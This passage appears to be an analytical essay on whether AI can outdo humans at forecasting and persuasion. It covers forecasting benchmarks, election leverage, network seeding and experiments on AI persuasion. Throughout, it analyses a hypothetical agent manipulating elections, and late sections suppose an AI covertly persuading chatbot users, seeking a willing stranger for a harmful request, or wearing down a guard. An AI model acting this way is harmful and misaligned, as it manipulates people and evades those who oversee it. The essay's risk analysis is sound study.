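In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool that people can keep under control, like electricity or the internet. They support this partly by predicting that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They reason that forecasts of such events have a large irreducible error and that trained people are already close to it. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

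The usual measure of a probability forecast, the Brier score, makes the claim precise. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose that q is the best probability anyone could give from the information obtainable. A forecaster who says p instead has an expected score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

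The second term is the irreducible error. If q is 0.8, the best possible forecaster scores 0.16 on average, and one who says 0.7 scores 0.17. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the first term is already small for trained people.

*AI and Its Consequences*, a list of predictions about AI, set the end of November 2026 as the deadline for a weaker version of the question, which is whether AIs would meaningfully outperform most trained humans working without AI. This version is weaker because an AI could pass that test and still fail to beat a good team. The list doesn't specify how large a lead would count as meaningful.

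### AI forecasters catch up

Tetlock spent years collecting predictions from political experts and checking them against events. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did little better than guessing. Tetlock later found a group of people who did much better, whom he called superforecasters. The term now covers anyone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments.

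The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a test with 500 questions in each round. Half the questions come from templates filled with public data, such as share prices or records of armed conflict, and half from platforms where people bet on or forecast events. The test uses a version of the Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, on a scale where answering 50 per cent every time earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Harford reports typical scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for general-purpose language models.

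In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then uses their reasoning to make the final forecast.

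A test of whether Cassi's system was less accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41 per cent of the time. The figure was 14 to 16 per cent for the other companies' systems. None of these differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters. In September the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) said more cautiously that the best models "approach" superforecaster accuracy.

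Metaculus compares the two sides more directly. Bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions at the same time, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Typical questions in spring 2026, according to Metaculus, asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using separate questions, which reduces the risk of choosing bots that were merely lucky, and combines their forecasts into one. It does the same with the professionals' forecasts. Negative scores mean that the bots did worse:

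| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3 per cent.

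*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which can be used to calculate the last interval in the table. That interval is wide enough to include a lead of several points for either side. The change since spring is also too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784), but the improvement since mid-2025 is far too large to be luck.

In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, but by summer only four did. Adding weaker bots to the team did not help, and all 274 together scored −12.08. In spring the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

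Preseen's AI came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with about fifty questions per season, according to Astral Codex Ten. By 20 August, AIs held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes such contests as closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind partly because an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

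### Old forecasts and borrowed prices

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, on different questions from those the AIs now answer. They hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although earlier experiments had found that teams do better than individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

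It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Harford reports that it was still gathering human forecasts when he wrote, and in November supporters of the parity claim were still citing the July comparison. A new round would fix the problem of the old baseline, but Good Judgment also wants teams, regular updates and questions that real decision makers have asked. Good Judgment notes that the questions meant to test judgement included whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo.

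Good Judgment also suspects that AIs copy market prices. On questions taken from prediction platforms, ForecastBench shows forecasters the platform's price from ten days earlier. A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by simply repeating that price:

| Forecaster, on questions from prediction platforms | Score, August 2026 |
|---|---|
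| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Somebody who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's AI | 76.6 |

Without the price, ForecastBench's own models hardly do better than saying 50 per cent every time. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better once the number of tests was allowed for, although the superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. The superforecasters also saw the price, so the comparison is fair to them on that count, but much of the accuracy on both sides came from the platforms' own forecasters. It is unclear how well Cassi's system would do without a price.

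According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times found that an AI predicted American interest-rate decisions as well as the market did, but no better, and that it cited market prices in its explanations. Some AI developers report trading profits, which suggests that AI does better in small markets.

Both objections are weaker for Metaculus, where people and bots answer new questions together, although a bot with web access might still find prices for similar questions. De Neufville says top human forecasters already use AI to find information, so a contest between humans and bots partly compares two ways of using AI.

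### A ceiling, or a point on a rising line

AI forecasters will catch up with people, then either stop improving, if people are already close to the irreducible error, or go past them, if people are far from it. Scores will be about equal at some point in either case, so equal scores can't show how close people are to that limit.

Nobody knows how much of the gap between a score of 68.9 and a perfect score forecasters could close, because nobody knows the best possible forecast for real political questions. Harford notes that 68.9 is much nearer to guessing than to omniscience. But omniscience may be out of reach for any forecaster. If the best possible forecast on every question were 80 per cent for one outcome, even a perfect judge of probabilities would score only 60.

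If AI clearly and repeatedly beat teams of superforecasters on new questions, without seeing market prices, that would refute the claim that people are near the limit of political forecasting. If several generations of stronger models, with more time and better data, only stayed level with people, that would suggest a ceiling. But the models and people might also be level because they rely on the same news reports and make the same mistakes.

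Either result would take many questions to establish. Suppose the best possible forecast is 80 per cent. A forecaster who says 70 per cent loses only 0.01 of a Brier point per question, and it typically takes about 250 such questions to distinguish that loss from chance. For a forecaster who says 75 per cent, it takes about 1,000. The spring tournament at Metaculus had 99 questions for both teams. Metaculus would need about 1,300 to narrow its margin of error from 3.6 points to one.

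One can look for errors that a better forecaster could have avoided. Superforecasters underestimated 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts did, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, during the year, and AI solved one in November. An event with a 5 per cent chance sometimes happens, but repeated errors in the same direction mean that the AI forecasts, as much as the human ones, could have been better.

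A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* looked for patterns in crowd forecasts on about one million questions across four platforms. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that events generally happened about as often as the crowds expected, but that forecasts in some highly consequential areas were consistently biased. Forecasters can remove such a bias by studying it. A forecaster can match the average frequency of events without being able to tell which ones will happen, so the good overall match is only limited evidence of skill.

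Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives another sign that betting-market prices are not the best possible forecasts. The superforecasters' forecasts from the day before the election had a better average Brier score over 16 races than Polymarket's (0.086 against 0.101). They kept their lead whichever way a close race in Alaska went. But the 16 races were not independent tests. The superforecasters gave the Democrats a higher chance than Polymarket did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and the Democrats won all four, so one correct judgement about the national mood could explain most of the difference.

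De Neufville thinks AI forecasters can still improve because some of their faults look easy to fix, such as being unable to open some web pages that a person can read. Political questions over several years may remain much harder. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a set of predictions for 2026 that an AI researcher made years in advance. The technical predictions mostly held up, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. This is only one forecaster's record, but it fits Barak and Edelman's view that the forecasting horizon is shorter in some fields than in others.

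### Predicting single lives

The clearest evidence of a low limit concerns individual people. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams of researchers used data on American children and their families from birth to age 9 to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The data came from a study that had followed more than 4,000 families and recorded nearly 13,000 variables. The organisers gave the teams the true outcomes for half the families and withheld others to test the predictions.

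The best predictions explained about 23 per cent of the variation in material hardship, 19 per cent in grades and roughly 5 per cent in the other outcomes. Even for material hardship, the typical error was only 12 per cent smaller than it would have been if the teams had predicted the average for everyone. Complex machine-learning models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions and went wrong on the same families, which suggests that they were limited by the data rather than by their skill.

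Better data could still improve these predictions. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed members of 40 of the families and found that some unexpected outcomes came from events after the last survey, while others came from circumstances the survey had not recorded. A much larger sample would also have given the teams more to learn from. An AI that could read somebody's messages every day would know far more about that person than these researchers did, and would not have to predict six years ahead. But an agent whose plan depends on what a particular stranger will do years from now should expect to be wrong often.

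Groups are easier to predict than individuals because many of the chance events in people's lives cancel out in an average. If the errors in predictions about 10,000 people are independent, the typical error in the predicted average is a hundredth of the typical error for one person. But errors that affect everybody in the same direction do not cancel. A poll of thousands of voters can still be several points off if one party's supporters are less willing to answer.

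### Florida and the 537 votes

In the 2000 American presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about 6 million. If 269 of his Florida voters had chosen Al Gore instead, Gore would have become president.

Before the election, nobody could have known that those 269 people mattered. A polling error of 3 percentage points in the gap between two candidates is about 180,000 votes in a state of that size, or 335 times Bush's margin. Suppose that the polls show an exact tie and that their typical error is 3 points. An agent who secretly improves one candidate's margin then has these chances of changing the winner:

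| Votes added to the candidate's margin | Chance of changing the winner |
|---|---|
| 537 | 0.1 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.2 per cent |
| 10,000 | 2.2 per cent |
| 100,000 | 21 per cent |

The agent would need about 230,000 votes to raise the candidate's chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent. An excellent forecaster would correctly call the race a toss-up, but the agent could not learn from that forecast how to win the race with a small intervention.

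The agent would also have to choose the right state. Gore won New Mexico by 366 votes in 2000, a smaller margin than Bush's in Florida, but reversing that result would not have changed who became president, because Bush won without New Mexico.

Small causes of large political events are easy to find in hindsight. In the 2000 US presidential election, Palm Beach County's ballot listed candidates on both sides of a central column of punch holes. Jonathan Wand and colleagues estimated in 2001 that this layout led more than 2,000 Democratic voters to choose the minor candidate Pat Buchanan by mistake. The official who designed the ballot chose the layout to fit larger type for elderly readers. Her decision probably changed the result of the election, but she could not have intended this, and a political opponent who wanted that result would have had no reason to think of changing the layout.

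After election day in 2000, everybody could see that Florida was a leverage point in the US presidential race. Both campaigns sent lawyers there, and the dispute ended when the Supreme Court stopped the recount five weeks after the election. An agent that waits for such evidence can find a leverage point much more easily than one that plans in advance, but its opponents will usually find it too.

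A campaign doesn't need to forecast the exact margin if it can move enough votes and can keep measuring opinion and shifting its effort between states. How many votes an AI could move is a question about persuasion, not forecasting. A forecast may itself influence events if people trust it enough to act on it. Harford cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who warns that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and that the surest way to predict where people will be is to force them to go there.

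### If somebody acts, what will follow?

A first step towards predicting the effect of an action is the conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. Alexander reports that the companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell AI forecasts of this type.

There is little evidence on how well AIs answer conditional forecasting questions. About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the AIs of the time did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and sometimes seemed not to understand what was being asked. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse at this than top superforecasters. They would not guess whether it was better or worse than the average intelligent person.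 The institute was preparing a new test, with results due a few months later.

A good conditional forecast can still mislead an agent about what its action would do. Alexander's example is an election during a bad economy. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the economy is bad before the vote, and that it then stays the same whoever wins. Voters choose the Democrats with a probability of 80 per cent if the economy is bad and 40 per cent if it is good. Out of 100 such cases, one would expect:

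| | Democrats win | Republicans win |
|---|---|---|
| Bad economy afterwards | 24 | 6 |
| Good economy afterwards | 28 | 42 |

In this example, the election result has no effect on the economy, but the economy is bad in 46 per cent of the cases where the Democrats win and in 13 per cent of the cases where the Republicans win. Both conditional forecasts are perfectly accurate, yet helping the Republicans win would not save the economy.

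Forecasters can correct for this by comparing cases that were alike before the vote. If the economy was already bad, it stays bad under either party, and the apparent effect disappears. Alexander points out that an AI can do this for many background conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out an important common cause, and more computing won't reveal the omission.

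Causal forecasts, which predict the effect of a decision, are hard to check because we can't observe what would have happened without that decision. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore uses *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to find the decision's true effect. They can then test whether an AI forecasts effects as well as it forecasts ordinary events. Real politics is harder to forecast than a game, but an AI that confuses predicting effects with predicting events in *Freeciv* will probably do the same elsewhere.

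The more actions an agent compares in its search for a small one with a large effect, the more likely it is that the top-ranked action is there because of a forecasting error. Suppose the agent considers 1,000 actions, none of which would change a candidate's support, and its forecasts of their effects have a typical error of 2 percentage points. The top-ranked action will appear to add about 6.5 points. The agent can guard against this by trying the most promising actions on a small scale and measuring the results. A campaign can test an advertisement this way by showing it to some voters and not to others, but a government can't test a decision to start a war.

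## Persuasion and social networks: moving many people through a few

People often choose songs, opinions and farming methods partly by copying one another, so an agent that persuades a few people may move many. But copying also makes it hard to predict what will spread, and choosing the best people to start with often helps less than one would expect. AI systems can now be more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. They have had much smaller effects when they argued covertly, and in election campaigns they have struggled to get strangers to reply.

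### Eight histories of the same songs

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let the same events unfold several times. They set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly users of a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and their downloads served as a measure of each song's quality. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many people in that world had already downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and started with no downloads.

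In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular ones less popular, than among people who chose alone. Different worlds also had different hits. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Duncan Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. In a second experiment, the site made copying easier by listing the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid, and success became more unequal and less predictable.

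A simple model shows how copying can make equally good songs unequally popular. Suppose that two such songs start with one download each, and that each new listener chooses a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. After many listeners, a song's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If 1,000 listeners each chose by tossing a coin instead, each song would almost always end up with between 47 and 53 per cent of the downloads.

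The same model has a leverage point that is easy to find. Suppose that an agent adds one fake download to the first song:

| Downloads when the agent acts | Expected final share of the first song |
|---|---|
| 1 each | 67 per cent |
| 10 each | 52.4 per cent |
| 100 each | 50.2 per cent |

The agent can't know the final share in advance, but it does know that acting early helps.

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor found a similar effect on a real news site in 2013. They gave randomly chosen comments a single positive vote when they were posted, which raised their final ratings by 25 per cent on average. A single negative vote had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it. Salganik and Watts tested a much larger deception in *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversing the songs' popularity rankings in an experiment with 12,207 people. Most songs' false popularity became real over time,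 but the best songs eventually recovered. A false signal therefore affects choices most when the options are similar in quality.

### How much of a post's success anyone can foresee

Researchers studying social media have far more data than record companies do. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites. They trained a model on the first three weeks and used it to predict how often users would share each tweet from the last week. Fewer than 3 per cent of tweets gained ten or more shares.

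| What the model knew | Variation in shares explained |
|---|---|
| The content, and how earlier tweets with the same link had done | Less than 5 per cent |
| Basic facts about the person posting, such as the number of followers | Nearly 20 per cent |
| The same, plus how well that person's earlier tweets had done | 42 per cent |
| The same, for the 183 million tweets with complete data | 48 per cent |

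The person's past success predicted how well a tweet would do almost as accurately as all the other information combined. Today's language models could learn much more from the tweets than the topic labels of 2015 captured. But that might not improve the predictions much, because even knowing how earlier tweets of the same link had done was little help.

Martin and colleagues suspect that most of the unexplained variation is due to chance. To test this, they simulated billions of cascades in an artificial network of 7 million people, where they knew how infectious each post was and who had posted it. When all posts were equally infectious, this knowledge explained about 93 per cent of the variation. When infectiousness typically varied by 15 per cent from post to post, the figure fell to 60 per cent, because the occasional highly infectious post can spread very widely or fail at once. These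 limits come from a simplified model and may be different on Twitter. The share of variation explained is also sensitive to a few extreme successes.

Forecasts improve greatly once a post has started to spread. Martin and colleagues set these forecasts aside, because knowing that a post is already doing well doesn't help anyone write the next one. An agent that adjusts its actions based on feedback can still use them. It can publish a hundred versions of a message, wait an hour and promote the few that people are sharing.

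### Choosing whom to persuade first

Suppose instead that the agent has its message and must decide whom to tell. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) studies this problem for marketing. In one of its models, each person who adopts a product gets a single chance to persuade each acquaintance, and succeeds with a known probability. The task is to choose a given number of initial adopters, called seeds, to maximize the average number of people who adopt the product.

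Moving many people through a few is tricky, as a network of ten people shows. Four of them have followers, and each of the four has an 80 per cent chance of persuading any given follower of theirs. The other six, numbered 1 to 6, have no followers.

| Seed | Followers | Expected number of adopters, including the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 2, 3 | 3.4 |
| Ben | 4, 5, 6 | 3.4 |
| Cat | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.2 |
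| Dan | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.2 |

If the agent can have two seeds and goes by follower count, it will choose Cat and Dan, who have the same four followers. Each follower resists both with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the expected total is 2 + 4 × 0.96 = 5.84.

A greedy method chooses one seed at a time, always taking the person who adds most to the total. It starts with Cat or Dan, who are equally good. If it takes Cat, adding Dan would bring only 1.64 more adopters, while adding Ann or Ben would bring 2.12. The method therefore adds Ann or Ben, for a total of 6.32. The best pair is Ann and Ben, with 6.8, but the method misses it because it has already chosen Cat.

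Follower counts can mislead in another way. Suppose an eleventh person, Eve, has only one follower, Cat. Starting with Eve produces 1 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 4.36 adopters on average, compared with 4.2 when starting with Cat.

In a network this small, anyone can check every pair. Kempe and colleagues also tested their method on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers, which has about 3 × 10⁸⁸ possible sets of 30 seeds. They proved that finding the best set is NP-hard. Even if followers always copied, one would have to decide whether a few people's followers together include everybody, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

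The greedy method nevertheless comes with a guarantee. Suppose that the best k seeds would reach M people on average, and that the greedy method has so far reached fewer. Adding all k of the best seeds would close the gap, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of it. The greedy method chooses someone at least as good. After k choices, the remaining gap is therefore at most

(1 − 1/k)ᵏ M

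For large k, this approaches M/e, or 37 per cent of M, and for smaller k it is less. The greedy method thus always achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible result. In practice the computer estimates each set's reach by simulation, which lowers this guarantee by a tiny fraction of a per cent. For 30 seeds in the physicists' network, the method compares only about 320,000 sets. In one version of the test, it reached about 18 per cent more people than choosing the physicists with the most links, and over 40 per cent more than choosing the most central ones.

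The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a new seed never adds more to a group of seeds than it would have added to part of that group. This condition fails if people adopt something only after several acquaintances have. If a hundred people will adopt a product only after both Ann and Ben have, seeding either one alone wins over none of them, so the greedy method has no reason to choose Ann or Ben. For models with fixed thresholds of this kind, Kempe and colleagues proved that no fast method can guarantee any useful fraction of the best result unless P equals NP.

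### A few more people at random

In the physicists' network, when each link had a 10 per cent chance of passing on the product, one well-chosen seed reached almost a quarter of the network. Adding other central physicists as seeds made almost no difference, because the first seed had usually reached them already. With more than 12 seeds, choosing people at random reached more people than choosing the most central or the best connected.

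Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi show in *Just a Few Seeds More* (2025) that this is typical of the model. In many kinds of random network, either a random set with a few extra seeds spreads a product further than the best possible set, or even the best set doesn't spread it far. Simulations on real networks gave similar results. In an example from *Are Influencers Overrated?*, a Stanford GSB article about the research, seven random people reach roughly as many others as the best five.

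An infectious product spreads through one large, well-connected group, and any seed inside that group can start the spread. If the group contains a quarter of the population, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of ten random seeds belongs to it. If the product isn't infectious, each seed persuades only a handful of people, and a seed's position in the network makes little difference to that number.

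Field experiments show where targeting does help. In *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, Beaman, Benyishay and colleagues mapped the social networks of 200 villages in Malawi, where a few farmers in each village were to learn a new technique. They used a network model to choose the farmers in some villages, and a government adviser chose them in others. Most farmers needed to hear about the technique from several people before they tried it, so the assumption of diminishing returns fails here. Choosing farmers with the network model could spread the technique further than the usual approach of leaving the choice to an adviser.

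Choosing whom to target doesn't always require a map of the social network. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues asked people in Indian villages who would be good at spreading news. In a trial covering 521 villages, they told either these nominees or randomly chosen villagers about monthly vaccination clinics. About 22 per cent more children received vaccinations in the villages where the nominees were told than in those where random villagers were. In a smaller trial in Honduras, David Kim and colleagues found that vitamins spread further when first given to friends named by random villagers than when first given to random villagers themselves. Vitamins first given to the best-connected people spread no further than those given to random villagers.

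Looking for the best seeds is worth the effort if each seed is expensive, if people need to hear from several others, or if somebody already knows the network, as a social media company does. In the example where seven random seeds do as well as five optimal ones, a map of the network is worth buying only if it costs less than two extra seeds. *Seeding with Costly Network Information*, by Eckles, Esfandiari and colleagues, presents methods for intermediate cases, where an agent can ask a limited number of questions about who knows whom. Choosing well also matters when the need for secrecy limits how many people an agent can approach. In the physicists' network, an agent that approaches only one person has about a one-in-four chance of starting a large cascade if it chooses at random, and a much better chance if it chooses well.

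### AI against champion debaters

An agent that has chosen a good seed still has to persuade that person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first three of its four studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

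The human persuaders were debaters, including four world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue for, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
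| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In their coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two studies was clearly more persuasive than the AI. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

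The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and limited its messages to human length, it did only as well as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved, whether or not the claims were true, and people could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones.

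We would not expect this from an AI that had found the one sentence to which a particular person is vulnerable. Personal tailoring has added little in other experiments too. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that adapting a message to the individual, or discussing it interactively, worked much better than one generic message. The evidence on discussion is mixed, because *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found conversations 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message. Hackenburg and colleagues do mention one way in which quantity could amount to a search. An AI that makes more claims is more likely to hit on an argument that appeals to the listener, without knowing beforehand which one will.

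### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion is easier than changing their behaviour. In their fourth study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour.

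*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with higher stakes, in which more than 400 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another person did not affect the amount they chose to give. The advisers were not trying to get a donation, so the result doesn't contradict the Save the Children study, but it suggests that talking to an AI has little effect on such choices unless the AI pushes in one direction.

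Most of the persuasion also wears off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared within five months. An agent trying to change a vote would therefore have more effect if it talked to people shortly before the election, and one that needed support for years would have to keep talking to them.

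### When people don't have to listen

In all these experiments, people had agreed to take part in a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a less obvious kind of influence by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

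| | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot could try to persuade users only when economic policy came up, and most people probably don't discuss it with a chatbot very often. A chatbot that steered conversations towards it might have had more effect, but users would also have been more likely to notice. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anybody into an openly persuasive conversation.

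Election campaigns have had the same problem. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7 per cent of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot. Even if every voter who replied shifted by 21 points, the average shift among all the targeted voters would be 0.017 × 21, or about 0.4 points, which is less than the covert chatbot achieved among its users.

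Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because many other things could have caused the polling error, and seeing an AI-made advertisement is different from having a conversation with an AI. AI may help even with advertising. In survey experiments with 19,145 people, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, though these participants, too, had agreed to pay attention.

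A shift of one point can still matter if it reaches enough people. In the earlier example of a tied race in a state with 6 million voters, suppose a quarter of them use the same chatbot, and it moves 1 per cent of those users from one candidate to the other. The margin changes by 30,000 votes, which gives the chatbot about a 7 per cent chance of changing the winner. This is probably generous, since people change their choice of candidate less readily than their views on economic policy. An AI company, or an AI that had taken control of a popular chatbot, could have this kind of influence, which no campaign could buy with text messages.

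### How low is the ceiling on manipulation?

In 2023, AI Impacts guessed that the limit on how well anyone can manipulate people is fairly low. It reasoned that an AI might try to simulate a person's brain, test many messages on the simulation and choose the one that worked best. But networks of neurons can be chaotic, with small differences growing substantially in less than a second, so the simulation would soon stop matching the person. It added that the best attainable manipulation would probably not rely on simulating the victim. It suggested checking its guess against the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but had not done so.

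The experiments of 2026 support part of this. The most persuasive AI systems succeeded by supplying many claims quickly, without anyone having to simulate a brain. Their effects on policy opinions were moderate at first and small after some months. But if the ceiling on persuasion is low, expert humans had not reached it, at least in text conversations, and the AI models that beat them were older and weaker than the best models of late 2026. The results are evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, though persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity is a very mild test of it.

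Chaos in the brain gives little reason to expect a low limit on how persuasive an AI can be, because a persuader can succeed on average without predicting each person's response. In these conversations, the AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten policy proposals and in nearly every group of listeners, even though nobody could predict the exact words of any reply. A persuader can also adjust after each reply.

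Average effects may also understate the danger when an AI needs only one person's help, because it can look for a willing person instead of a perfect argument. If one stranger in a hundred would agree to a harmful request, an AI that asks 300 strangers has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. However, anyone who refuses might report the attempt. An AI that can talk only to a single guard can't choose whom to ask, but if it has hours of conversation, it can try many arguments and watch how the guard responds.

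### Predicting which small nudge will work

An agent could also influence people with small changes to their surroundings, such as a reminder or different wording. Researchers find out which of these work by running megastudies, which test many interventions on one large population at once. In 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes for encouraging exercise on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45 per cent of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9 and 27 per cent. The most successful gave people a tiny extra reward for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8 per cent of the programmes still had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

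Outside experts' and members of the public's forecasts of the results had almost no relation to how well the programmes worked. The following year, Milkman's group published a test of 22 text messages that encouraged nearly 690,000 pharmacy customers to get a flu vaccination. Neither experts nor laypeople had expected the best message to be the one that told customers a vaccine was waiting for them.

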